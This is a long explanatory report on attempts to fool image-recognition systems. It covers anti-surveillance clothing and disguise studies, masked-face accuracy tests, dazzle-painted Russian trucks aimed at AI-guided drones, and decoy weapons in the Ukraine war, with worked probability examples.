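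The Imou result is rare evidence from a finished product, but it concerns detecting people, not recognising faces. A patterned jumper may lead one model to label its wearer a giraffe, as some makers advertise, but it doesn't change the wearer's faceprint, so another model can still find the uncovered face and compare it with a watchlist.

In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, published in August 2026, the American security expert Bruce Schneier warned against relying on such products. He called them "mostly security theater", meaning that they make people feel safer without protecting them. He argued that nobody has reason to trust the clothes without serious testing, and that even a successful test might not hold for the next version of the software. The second problem is harder to solve because police can update their software without telling anyone, and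 the wearer can't update a garment in response.

Schneier also quoted a commentator named Bell, who agreed that the products were untested but valued them as a visible sign of resistance. Similarly, Cap_able's founder, Rachele Didero, told Domus in *A fashion brand wants to make you invisible to AI surveillance systems* (2026) that she designs the garments "to make a problem visible and to provoke a reaction". In response to criticism that personal experiments are too individualistic, Harvey argues that they help people question opaque systems and can lead to collective action. He also wants legal limits on surveillance.

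The makeup has had some success as a protest. The Dazzle Club's walks drew press coverage and many inquiries from the public, and unusual makeup can start a conversation about cameras that most passers-by ignore. It can do this even if it doesn't defeat the software, but only if people notice the wearer, and being noticed is a risk for anyone the police are looking for.

Didero acknowledges that her garments will not work forever, but says in The New York Sun's *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology* that the owner will still have "a beautiful garment with a deep meaning". That may satisfy someone who bought it as a statement, but a person who wears it to avoid arrest needs it to keep working.

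## Disguises tested on 39 people and again on newer software

Anyone who keeps a video of a disguised person can search it again later with newer software. In July 2023 Petrelli and colleagues filmed people in seven disguises and measured how often open-source facial recognition identified them. In January 2024 they ran the same footage through newer software, which identified many more of the wearers. When the team enlarged the database of possible matches from 39 faces to about 3,000, some of the disguises became effective again.

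### From 120 ideas to seven disguises

Petrelli and colleagues asked six product designers how they would avoid facial recognition, without discussing what the software could do. Attacks on facial recognition usually start from a known weakness in the software. The designers produced 120 ideas in a two-hour workshop, which the researchers reduced to 50. During the lockdown of spring 2021, the researchers tested most of these on themselves using two recognition models and found that 19 worked.

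According to the researchers, every disguise that worked hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose. Masks and false noses that left this area visible failed, as did most of the makeup. One geometric makeup design worked, even though nobody had computed it for a particular model.

Three of the seven disguises in the main tests were snoods (thin cloth tubes pulled up over the face) printed with lines, blobs or crosses. The fourth was a pair of safety goggles. The other three used light: glasses with small lamps, a hat that lit the face from its brim, and a cap that cast moving colours on the face. For comfort and safety, the team gave the glasses and the cap weaker lights than the versions that had worked in the laboratory, and later called this a mistake. The results for these two don't show how well stronger lights would have worked.

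### The hall, the corridor and the gate

Fourteen white participants first walked through a hall, along a corridor and up to a camera at face height, as at a passport gate. Both recognition models identified everyone without a disguise at the gate, but one of them identified at most 70% of the same people in the hall and the corridor.

The cameras' positions probably explain much of this. The stored photographs showed each person from the front, but the hall camera was high in a corner and the corridor camera was above a door. From above, the brow can hide part of the eyes, and the software's alignment step can't restore features the camera did not record. The corridor also had a row of spotlights, so the light on a face changed sharply every few steps. The researchers did not test angle and light separately. They suggest a better camera might have helped.

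A high camera can therefore make people harder to recognise even without a disguise. It may also change which disguise works best. In the corridor, the better of the two models still recognised more than 70% of people in the snood with lines, which was the most effective disguise in the later test at the gate. The team used only the gate for that test because conditions there were the most favourable for recognition, which made it the hardest test of the disguises.

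### The same footage six months later

For the main test, 39 people walked up to the gate camera in 11 conditions: without a disguise, in each snood, in the goggles, and in each of the three lighted accessories with the lights on and off. This gave 429 clips. Twenty-two participants were white, nine were from India (described in the paper as brown) and eight were from Nigeria (described as black).

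The researchers combined three face detectors, six recognition models and three ways of measuring the distance between faceprints. They ran every clip through all 54 combinations, which produced 23,166 results. The software compared two frames a second with one photograph of each participant and assigned the clip to the person it named most often. Accuracy is the share of clips it assigned to the right person.

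If the software matched the right person in three frames and somebody else in seven, the study would count the clip as a failure to identify the person, but a police system might still have alerted an officer.

For each disguise, the table gives the accuracy of the best configuration on the white participants.

| Disguise | Best result, 2023 | Best result, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
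| Snood with crosses | 48% | 95% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 90% |
| Snood with lines | 18% | 76% |
| Goggles | 40% | 68% |
| Glasses, lights on | 59% | 73% |
| Cap, coloured lights on | 68% | 76% |
| Hat, white light on | 55% | 45% |

Most of the best results in 2024 came from QMagFace, a model that estimates the quality of each face image, including its light and pose, and accounts for this when comparing faces. Its designers wanted it to cope with difficult pictures in general, and it could recognise people through the snoods without being designed for them.

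ElasticFace, which produced some of the other best results, came out in 2022, before the filming. Part of the gain in the table therefore came from choosing better software rather than from six months of progress. A wearer in July 2023 could already have met a system better than those in the first test.

The 33% figure for the snood with blobs is also misleading. The configuration that produced it found only six faces in all the clips of white participants wearing that snood, so it could have identified at most two correctly. The percentage must exclude clips in which the software found no face. Another configuration may have identified more people correctly while making more mistakes.

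The hat with the white light was the only disguise for which the best result for white participants got worse. The difference is about two people out of 22, which could be chance. Still, light might hold up better than cloth because a bright lamp washes out the nose and outline of a pale face, and newer software cannot recover details missing from the recording. The snoods were printed on tights, which are thin and probably left more of the face's shape visible.

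For the participants from India, the best accuracy rose from 33% to 100% with the lined snood and from 44% to 89% with the goggles. The disguises remained more effective for those from Nigeria, for whom the best accuracy in 2024 was 100% with crosses, 62% with lines, 50% with blobs and 38% with goggles. The goggles figure had been 43% in 2023, but with eight people in the group, both figures probably represent three correct identifications.

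Petrelli and colleagues' tables don't support their conclusion that the lighted hat made black participants easier to recognise. In 2023 the best accuracy for this group was 75% with the light on, 88% with the light off and 88% without a hat.

### Picking the winner afterwards

The best results overstate what a single system would achieve, because the researchers chose a different configuration for each disguise after seeing the results. If 54 configurations each had an independent 20% chance of recognising each wearer, the best of them would probably recognise at least nine of 22 people (about 41%) by luck. Real configurations share parts and tend to make the same mistakes, which makes this effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

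In one extreme example, the best configuration of 2024 identified 62% of the Nigerian group when they wore the snood with lines. A QMagFace configuration that was among the best overall identified none of them.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the results of one configuration from each year, which avoids choosing a winner for every disguise:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_{\text{gender}} + b_{\text{ethnicity}} + b_{\text{disguise}}$$

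Here $p$ is the chance of recognition and $p/(1-p)$ the odds. A disguise multiplies the odds by $e^{b}$, where $b$ is its coefficient. The snood with lines had a coefficient of −3.00 with the older software, which cut the odds of recognition to 5% of those for a bare face, and −1.44 with the newer software, which cut them to 24%. If a system recognises a bare face 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3, and the snood would lower recognition to about 10% using the older software's coefficient and 36% using the newer one's.

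The effect of the other two snoods also shrank. The goggles cut the odds to about a quarter with both the older and the newer software, and the lighted hat cut them to 42% with the older and 30% with the newer. So relative to a bare face, the newer software handled the patterned cloth much better, but not the goggles or the light. The statistical model appears to treat every frame as a separate observation, but neighbouring frames are alike, so its margins of error are probably too narrow.

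### Thirty-nine faces or three thousand

The first database contained only the participants, so the software had to tell each person apart from just 38 others. Petrelli and colleagues then added pictures from a public collection, bringing the database to about 3,000 faces, and repeated the test with one QMagFace configuration. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy with the small database, then with the large one.

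| Disguise | White | Brown | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 95% | 100% / 100% | 88% / 88% |
| Snood with crosses | 95% / 68% | 100% / 75% | 88% / 75% |
| Snood with blobs | 71% / 30% | 78% / 75% | 38% / 38% |
| Snood with lines | 62% / 20% | 78% / 75% | 0% / 12% |
| Goggles | 50% / 24% | 67% / 11% | 38% / 12% |
| Hat, white light on | 32% / 24% | 89% / 89% | 75% / 75% |

Bare faces were nearly as easy to recognise as before, but white participants in the snoods with lines and blobs were again hard to identify. A disguised faceprint lies further from its owner's photograph, so a stranger's photograph is more likely to be closer. If a disguised faceprint has a 99.95% chance of being closer to its owner's photograph than to any one stranger's, and the comparisons are independent, the owner's photograph will be the closest match 98% of the time against 38 strangers but only 22% of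 the time against 3,000. This calculation is too simple for real faces, since it gives 61% for 1,000 faces, yet the researchers found no significant difference between databases of 1,000 and 3,000.

This protection may not carry over to a police watchlist. In the study, the right photograph loses the vote when a stranger's photograph is a closer match. A system that raises an alert for every match above a threshold would still report the right person, because adding strangers doesn't change that person's score. More strangers would also produce more false alerts, and the police might then raise the threshold, which would help the person in disguise.

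The British police test of 2022, with its recognition rate of 89%, also shows how a longer watchlist affects a threshold system. According to Petrelli and colleagues, the recognition rate was the same whether the watchlist had 1,000 names or 10,000, but false alerts rose from one in 60,000 passers-by to one in 6,000. Both work out at one false match in 60 million comparisons, so false alerts rose because the software compared each passer-by with ten times as many names.

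The researchers' best results for bare faces, between 88% and 100%, are close to the police figure, and they take this as a sign that their set-up was realistic. The similarity is weak evidence of that, because their participants walked alone towards a camera at face height, while the police recorded people in a street. The researchers' figures also come from the best of 54 configurations, whereas the police figure wasn't selected this way. Police software may also have improved since 2022.

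### People with common faces

The same few people accounted for many of the mistaken identities. In the 2023 test, the software misidentified white participants as one bearded Indian man 55 times in the single condition without disguises, more often than as anyone else. It made the same mistake about 950 times across the ten disguised conditions, or about 95 times per condition. With the newer software, the most frequent wrong match was an Indian woman.

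Petrelli and colleagues suggest that the man has a "common face" and found no better explanation. An earlier study of digitally altered photographs found that software mostly confuses people within the same ethnic group, but in many of the mistakes here, it confused people from different groups.

Someone wearing a disguise can therefore unintentionally send the police after a bystander. The officer who checks the match is supposed to prevent this, but a snood over the face makes that check harder too. The officer may see only hair, build and clothes, and the stored photograph may not show all of these.

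### Searching old footage again

A protester who wants to remain unidentified for years has a harder task than someone who only needs to get through a gate once, because the disguise has to defeat every model that anyone later runs on the recording. If five later searches each had an independent 20% chance of identifying the protester, the protester would escape all five only 33% of the time. Models trained on similar pictures often fail on the same faces, so the true chance of escape is probably higher.

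The risk also depends on how many people the police compare the wearer with. Searching a large database resembles the test with 3,000 faces, in which QMagFace identified 20% of white participants in the snood with lines. Checking a short list of suspects, such as the known members of a group, is closer to the test with 39 faces, where the figure was 62%. A disguise that works against a search of a national database may therefore fail once an informer or a phone record has reduced the number of suspects.

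None of this matters if the footage no longer exists or nobody has a reason to search it again. The wearer seldom knows whether either is true, and can't change the disguise after being filmed.

Police may not always benefit from storing more pictures of a suspect. When Petrelli and colleagues added four video frames of each participant to the original photograph, accuracy on bare faces fell by about 20% for the two best configurations of 2023. The researchers suspect that the extra poses made different people's entries more alike. Accuracy on disguised faces hardly changed, probably because it was already low.

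### Face masks during the pandemic

A far larger test of covered faces began in 2020, when travellers around the world were wearing masks because of the pandemic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests facial recognition algorithms that companies submit. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) reported NIST's first results with masks, for 89 algorithms submitted before mid-March 2020.

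The researchers digitally added masks to photographs of travellers entering the United States and compared them with the unmasked photographs from the travellers' applications for visas and other immigration benefits. They used 6.2 million images of a million people. Each comparison was one-to-one, with the threshold set so that the software wrongly matched at most one in 100,000 pairs of different people.

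The most accurate algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of travellers without masks and about 5% with the largest masks, which covered about 70% of the face. Some algorithms that had failed on fewer than 1% of bare faces failed on 20% to 50% of masked ones.

By November the team had tested 65 newer algorithms for *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (2020). The median error on masked faces was about 25% lower than before the pandemic, and some developers had cut their error to a tenth of its earlier level. *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks* (2020), a conference presentation by the same team, showed one developer's failure rate falling from 43% before March to 5% in July. It estimated that masks had set the technology back by two to three years.

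The only later figures here come from Neurotechnology, a company that sells facial recognition. Its *FRTE Face Masks Effects* describes the December 2023 standings in NIST's ongoing test.

| Algorithms | Failures without masks | Failures with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, submitted before mid-March 2020 | 0.3% | About 5% with the largest masks |
| Most accurate, November 2020 | 0.3–0.5% | 2.4–5% |
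| Most accurate, December 2023, according to Neurotechnology | 0.13% | 0.60% |

The company gives a threshold of one false match in a million for 2023, ten times as strict as in 2020. If the masks were comparable, the improvement may be larger than the table suggests.

NIST did not know which developers had adapted their software to masks, but it described how they could. The software would first check whether the face has a mask. If so, it would compare only the area around the eyes, which a mask leaves visible. Otherwise, it would compare the whole face. For the median newer algorithm, a mask worn below the nose multiplied the failures by about 6, a mask in the usual position by 20, and one that reached almost to the eyes by 30. That fits the early laboratory tests by Petrelli and colleagues, in which masks failed as disguises unless they hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose.

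Developers had a strong commercial reason to make their systems work on masked faces, because airports and employers needed this. Few customers need software that recognises people in patterned snoods, so a rare disguise might keep working for longer than a common one. However, QMagFace recognised people in the snoods even without that demand.

A masked person in the street is more likely to avoid recognition than these percentages suggest. The travellers were mostly looking at the camera, and the software compared each with one photograph, not a whole watchlist. The British police test of 2022 allowed one false match in 60 million comparisons, a limit 600 times as strict as NIST's in 2020. At that limit, the same algorithms would miss more masked faces.

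Masks also make false matches between recordings more likely. When both pictures showed a masked face, most of the algorithms that Ngan and colleagues tested produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold. An investigator who tries to trace a masked protester from one march to the next may therefore mistake two different people for one.

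## Striped trucks, tyres on bombers and targets missing from the training images

In late May 2026 Russian military bloggers began posting pictures of army trucks covered in black and white stripes. They said the paint was meant to confuse Ukrainian drones that use image recognition to find targets. Nothing suggests that anyone used a detector to compute the patterns, as researchers do with adversarial camouflage. The paint might work simply because the drones' training images contain no striped trucks. Russia has a powerful army, but almost anyone could afford to paint trucks this way.

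### The trucks and the Hornet drone

*Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns on the trucks: roughly straight zebra stripes and a swirling design that resembles leaves. Both cover most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres. Similar dazzle paint on First World War ships only had to make a submarine crew misjudge the ship's course and speed before firing a torpedo. A drone can correct its course until it hits, so a truck's paint has to stop the drone's software from recognising the truck.

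The paint appeared while Ukraine was attacking supply roads up to 200 kilometres behind the front, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of the Azov corps, part of Ukraine's National Guard, says Ukraine strikes so far back because supplies there travel in trucks and tankers, on more roads than Russia can defend, while supplies close to the front travel in backpacks and cars. Destroying a car near the front may deprive Russia of about 40 litres of fuel, while a tanker carries several tonnes.

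The Hornet, an American-made fixed-wing polystyrene drone, is one of the main weapons in this campaign. Forsal.pl's *Ukraina demoluje logistykę Rosjan jak nigdy. To zasługa dronów Hornet* (2026) puts its price at about €5,000 and its warhead at 5 kg. In Teslova's *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (2026), Nick Brown of the defence-intelligence company Janes says the software learned from thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

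Forsal.pl also cites Julian Röpcke, a journalist at the German newspaper Bild, who described the operator's screen. The software marks possible targets in green, objects designated in advance or picked out by the operator in purple, and the one the operator has decided to attack in red. The drone then steers itself into the target. RFE/RL notes that this could allow one person to oversee several drones.

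Accounts differ on whether a person approves each strike. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's programme for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every one. The Azov officer told TWZ that the drones can find, recognise and hit a target without an operator, but that his corps leaves the decision to a person. Dmitry Kuzyakin, a Russian drone designer, describes a more automatic process in Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), in which the Hornet flies a set distance to a road, turns along it and searches for the types of object in its database. Both sides have an interest in how much human control people believe there is, and no independent source has confirmed either version.

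How much the paint can achieve depends on how closely a person watches the video. Suppose that the software flags a truck with probability $p$ and that the operator would notice an unflagged truck with probability $q$. If the two are independent, the chance of finding the truck is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)(1-q)$$

The table assumes, purely for illustration, that stripes reduce $p$ from 90% to 50%.

| Who watches the video | Plain truck found | Striped truck found |
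|---|---|---|
| An operator with one drone, who notices 80% of unflagged trucks | 98% | 90% |
| An operator with many drones, who notices 10% | 91% | 55% |
| Nobody | 90% | 50% |

Stripes also make a truck easier for people to see. If they raised the first operator's chance of noticing it from 80% to 95%, that operator would find striped trucks as often as plain ones. Newdick therefore thinks that the paint only makes sense where no Ukrainian is likely to look, and that it mainly helps trucks avoid detection by drones searching on their own. Once an operator has selected the truck, the paint may not help, because software that follows an object by its appearance doesn't need to recognise it as a truck. Bold stripes might even make the truck easier to follow.

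### Why unfamiliar paint may lower the score

Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns to associate colours, patterns, textures and gradients with a label. For Russian military vehicles, useful clues might include forest-green paint and the letter Z, a symbol of the invasion. A person knows that a repainted truck is still a truck, but a detector learns to rely on whatever helps predict the label in its training images. If nearly all the army trucks in those images are green, it learns to treat green paint as evidence of an army truck.

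A much simplified detector shows how this can go wrong. It adds up the evidence from several features to get a total $z$, and turns that total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the total starts at −2, because most things in a picture are not army trucks. The detector adds 2 for the outline of a truck, 1 for wheels and 1 for dark green paint. A plain truck gets a total of 2, which gives a score of 0.88. Stripes remove the evidence from the green paint. They also cover the tyres, which might halve the evidence from the wheels. The total falls to 0.5 and the score to 0.62, which is still above a threshold of 0.5. If the stripes also break up the outline, so that it adds only 1, the score falls to 0.38 and the detector no longer reports the truck.

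In this example the paint has to disrupt several features at once. A real detector combines far more, and outsiders don't know how much weight the Hornet's software gives to colour. Some patterns may do nothing, and the painter can't see the scores to tell which ones work.

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, describes a more extreme case of unfamiliar appearance in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). A team from DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent several days training a system to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it. Eight Marines then tried to reach the sensor undetected, and the system reportedly missed all of them. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one covered himself with branches from a fir tree.

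The system had learned from people walking upright, and a moving box looked nothing like them. A human guard would probably have found it suspicious. But the system in the story was experimental and had only a few days of training, so it is a poor guide to a weapon trained on thousands of hours of video. The box also hid the Marines' shape, whereas a striped truck's cab, wheels and cargo bed are still visible.

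In aerial photographs edited by Fang and colleagues, ordinary repainting lowered the detector's average precision, but far less than computed paintwork did. This gives a rough idea of what ordinary repainting can do, but the researchers did not test stripes, which may work better or worse than the patterns they used.

The effect also depends on distance. From far enough away, the stripes blend into grey, and the image shows a truck with an ordinary outline in an unusual colour. The paint would then hide only the truck's usual colour, and the detector could still use its outline and other clues.

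The Russian military channel Two Majors asked the chatbots Perplexity, Gemini and Grok to identify a striped truck, and reported that they recognised both the truck and the camouflage. The channel joked that the paint would help only a KAMAZ driving in a herd of zebras, according to Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026). But those chatbots run on large computers and can take several seconds per picture, whereas a small drone has to search moving video with its onboard computer, and the truck may fill only a small part of the frame.

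### Tyres on the wings of bombers

Russia had already tried to make aircraft look unfamiliar to software by laying old tyres on the wings and fuselages of parked bombers, starting in about August 2023. Newdick recalls that his publication, TWZ, suggested at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse image-matching seekers on Ukrainian missiles and drones. These seekers compare their camera's view with stored information about the target. Rows of dark circles change a wing's texture and interrupt its edges, though a person can still see an aeroplane underneath.

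In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a discussion about AI that "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. Newdick treats this as confirmation of TWZ's theory. Her remark supports the idea that tyres can make planes harder for some models to identify, but she gave no failure rate and did not say that tyres had saved an aircraft from a particular weapon.

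On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that it had hidden in trucks and launched nearby. Its videos show drones reaching Tu-95 bombers that had tyres on their wings. The tyres did not protect those aircraft, but according to Ukrainian accounts, pilots steered the drones over a video link, with software to help if the connection failed. Because the pilots could recognise a bomber themselves, the attack is weak evidence about whether tyres can mislead a seeker that has to find the aircraft alone.

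The striped trucks are hard to judge for the same reason. A video of a drone hitting one would show that the paint doesn't stop every attack. To tell whether the detector had failed, viewers would also need to know whether the software or a person had found the truck.

### Confident claims and missing hit rates

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint may work better than many people realise, because it makes the trucks look unlike the images the detector was trained on. De Cubber said that if the patterns are missing from the drone's database, they will "certainly have an effect" on the detector. Neither claimed that the effect would be large enough to save a truck, and Humphreys expected any one pattern to work only briefly.

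Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, denied that the stripes had any effect. "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos," he said on 3 June in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures, and the first pictures of the striped vehicles had appeared only days earlier. He would also have little reason to tell Russia if the cheap paint were working.

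Charter 97 reports that the Russian channel Military Informant thought the paint was unlikely to affect current drone software, but added that this could only be settled in practice. The blogger Kirill Fedorov considered the paint useless against a manually steered drone. Their doubts may deserve slightly more trust than Kolesnyk's denial, since they presumably want the paint to work, but neither they nor Kolesnyk had measurements.

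Analysts quoted by France 24, in an article Modern Ghana reprinted as *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), said the paint's effect depends partly on the type of camera. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, said the paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relied mainly on thermal images. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said the result would also depend on how the drone combines its cameras and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature. An engine stays warm under any pattern, although black stripes heat up more than white ones in sunshine and might show faintly on a thermal camera.

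By late October 2026 neither side appeared to have published hit rates for striped and plain trucks, and the available figures only count attacks. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank cited by Forsal.pl, recorded 41 medium-range Ukrainian strikes in January, 61 in February and 115 in March. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* reports that an open-source group confirmed the locations of 130 May strikes on Russian supply vehicles. A rising count may only mean that Ukraine launched more drones.

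Measuring the effect of the paint would require knowing how many striped and plain trucks used the same roads, and how many of each the drones hit. If the drones hit one truck in ten and the paint did nothing, a group of ten striped trucks would all survive 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With so few striped trucks, finding none burned would be weak evidence that the paint worked.

Videos of strikes have the opposite bias. Ukrainian units publish their hits, so the public doesn't see the trucks that drones flew past. The Ukrainian software teams could best test whether the stripes work by running the detector on recorded video and comparing its scores for striped and unstriped trucks, but they have no reason to publish the result.

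### What each round of paint and retraining costs

Humphreys expects a repeating cycle, in which Ukraine retrains the software on thousands of images of dazzle paint and Russia then changes the pattern. The costs fall differently at each step:

1. **New paint.** Russia pays for materials and labour on every truck. Marijan calls the method relatively quick and cheap. If painting takes four working hours, a thousand trucks take 4,000 hours.
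2. **Lost detections.** If the pattern works, Ukraine pays most, because cargo gets through and some drones fly their route without finding a target. Russia also pays when an operator notices a truck because of its stripes.
3. **Fresh images.** Ukraine can collect these cheaply from its drones' video. However, someone has to find the trucks that the software missed, and a hundred frames of one truck teach a detector less than single frames of a hundred trucks.
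4. **Retraining.** Ukraine pays engineers to label the images, retrain the detector and test it, after which units have to update their drones. Labelling 5,000 images at a minute each takes about 83 hours. The amount of labelling is the same whether Russia has painted a hundred trucks or ten thousand.
5. **Another pattern.** Russia has to paint every truck again, while Ukraine has to collect new images.

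For a large fleet, repainting may therefore take Russia more labour than retraining takes Ukraine. Russia may still consider it worthwhile if the paint protects valuable cargo for a few weeks. Russia could also save labour by painting only a few trucks in each pattern, which would leave Ukraine with fewer images of any one pattern.

Newdick asks how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of patterns, and reports Moore's warning that programmers could spend a great deal of time on such problems and gain very little once a new pattern arrived. But they could prepare for many patterns at once by digitally painting the trucks in existing training images with thousands of random designs, so that colour no longer helps predict the label. The detector should then rely more on shape, and a new pattern should have less effect. This is harder if each design also conceals part of the shape.

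Stripes can also make a truck easier to detect. Newdick points out that developers could train a detector to look for them, since nothing else on the battlefield looks similar. Suppose the simplified detector above is retrained to add 3 to its total for stripes. The truck that had scored 0.38 would now score 0.92, slightly more than it would without the paint. Russia would then have to pay to remove the paint.

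The painters might learn more from crashed drones than from which trucks are lost on the road. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage of a Russian drone. If Russian engineers recovered equally readable software from a Hornet, they could test designs before painting a truck, or use the detector to compute a design meant to fool it. There is no public evidence that they have done so.

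Later sightings fit a continuing cycle but don't prove it. In July a Brave1 spokesman acknowledged that Russia was adapting but claimed Ukraine was adapting faster, according to Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a translation from The Economist. The article adds that some Russian drones now have dazzle patterns too, presumably to confuse Ukrainian interceptor drones. In August a photograph showed a Russian cargo ship in similar paint. Centrum.cz's *Ruská Baltská flotila maskuje lodě jako „domy s okny“* (2026) describes warships painted with stripes or house fronts and notes that nobody has verified the effect in combat.

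Also in August, Petro Andriushchenko, who heads a Ukrainian centre that studies the occupation, reported that Russia had begun painting military trucks orange instead of blue. He did not know whether this was meant to confuse drones or the blue paint had run out. TSN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки в інший колір* says there is no confirmation that drones were the reason.

### When a wider detector endangers civilians

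Orange paint may create a different problem from stripes. Stripes make a truck look unlike other vehicles, but orange or blue paint can make it resemble road-maintenance equipment or a civilian tanker. OBOZ.UA's *Россияне начали красить военные машины в другой цвет* argues that such colours make operators spend time checking a target and may lead them to let it go. If Ukraine retrained its software to treat orange trucks as military, the software would catch more disguised vehicles but could also flag the civilian ones they imitate.

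De Cubber described the same danger with buses, where a detector trained on military buses might also label school buses as military. Marijan warned that a detector trained too aggressively on stripes might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Random repainting of the training images is also risky, because software that ignores colour and relies on shape may be less able to distinguish an army truck from a civilian truck of the same model.

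Suppose that 900 civilian and 100 military trucks use a road, and that a detector flags 90% of the military trucks and 1% of the civilian ones. It flags 90 military trucks and nine civilian ones. Disguises then reduce the share of military trucks flagged to 50%. The developers lower the detection threshold until the detector flags 90 military trucks again, which raises the share of civilian trucks flagged to 5%. The detector now flags 45 civilian trucks, a third of all the trucks it flags.

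A careful operator can prevent most of the resulting mistakes. If the operator rejects nine in ten wrongly flagged vehicles, about one civilian truck remains a target before the change and four or five afterwards. But the operator also has more vehicles to check, and each check takes longer when military trucks have civilian colours. An operator with several drones in the air has less time for each decision, and a drone that strikes without confirmation would have no such check.

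Russian state media already claim that Hornet drones attack civilians. Feshchuk (2026), in *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*, says the drones use AI to target civilian buses, citing Kuzyakin. Kuzyakin is quoted as saying only that such a system could hit a bus because nobody knows what its software will do. Forsal.pl says the Hornet's developers trained it to distinguish civilian from military vehicles. Neither source gives an error rate, and a rate measured on plain green trucks would not show how often the software confuses military and civilian vehicles once army trucks are orange.

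## Decoy weapons, vehicles and soldiers in the Ukraine war

Since 2022 both armies in Ukraine have set out dummy weapons, vehicles and soldiers. A decoy has to look like something the enemy expects to find and wants to destroy, whereas dazzle paint is supposed to make a truck look unlike anything in the software's training images. In almost every case with a detailed account, the decoy had to deceive a person watching drone video, and none shows software picking a decoy as a target on its own.

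### Wooden rocket launchers

By August 2022 the United States had given Ukraine 16 HIMARS, truck-mounted launchers whose rockets reach about 80 kilometres. Russia's defence minister had ordered his generals to make long-range launchers a priority target. That August The Washington Post reported that Ukraine was setting out wooden replicas of the HIMARS. Within a few weeks the replicas had drawn at least ten Kalibrs, cruise missiles that Russian ships fire from the Black Sea.

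Russian drones found the replicas and sent their locations to the ships. The newspaper mentions no recognition software, so a person probably identified each launcher on the drone's video. In that case, the replica had to deceive only that person, because the ship was firing at a reported location.

The figure of ten missiles comes from one senior Ukrainian official, who spoke anonymously. Reporters saw photographs of the replicas, but those don't show how many missiles Russia fired at them. The official also didn't say how many replicas there were, and ten missiles drawn by 15 replicas would be a very different result from ten drawn by 200.

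If the number is right, the loss mattered because, according to American officials, Russia was running low on precision missiles and export controls on microchips made them harder to replace. Rob Lee, a military analyst, pointed out that a Kalibr fired at a fake launcher in a field can't be used against a city.

### One real launcher among four

Suppose a real launcher stands among three perfect decoys and the attacker has one missile. The chance of hitting the real launcher is 25%. Now suppose software inspects all four objects first. It always accepts the real launcher, but it wrongly accepts each decoy, independently, 10% of the time. The attacker picks at random from the objects the software accepts.

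| Decoys the software accepts | How often this happens | Chance of hitting the real launcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 24.3% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 25% |

Weighted by how often each case occurs, the chance is about 86%. For any number of decoys $n$, if the software accepts each decoy with probability $q$ and the real launcher with probability $a$, the chance is

$$P = a \cdot \frac{1-(1-q)^{n+1}}{(n+1)\,q}$$

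In the example, this is $(1 - 0.9^4)/(4 \times 0.1)$, or about 86%. The defender would need 39 decoys instead of three to bring the chance back down to 25%.

Identical decoys would protect the launcher even less, because software that rejects one copy will probably reject the others. If the software accepts all three copies 10% of the time and otherwise rejects all three, the attacker hits the real launcher in 92.5% of cases.

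Hiding the real launcher can help more than adding decoys. If camouflage lowers $a$ from 1 to 0.5, the chance falls from 86% to 43% with the same three decoys.

Russian units appear to combine the two methods. In December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* described a dummy mobile launcher that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade had found. According to the brigade, Russian units place such dummies in view near real weapons that they hide much better. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone crews searching for the source may find the dummy first, mistake it for the gun and stop searching.

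The brigade's spokesman also described a damaged tank that Russian soldiers had disguised as the one that had just fired. The working tank stood in a shelter nearby. Both tricks were meant to fool human drone operators, and neither account mentions software.

### Ammunition and analysts' time

Decoys may use up missiles even if the attacker eventually destroys the real launcher. Suppose the attacker fires at one object after another until the launcher is destroyed. Each decoy that fools the attacker has an even chance of being fired at before the launcher, so three perfect decoys raise the average number of missiles used from 1 to 2.5. With the software in the example, the average is only 1.15.

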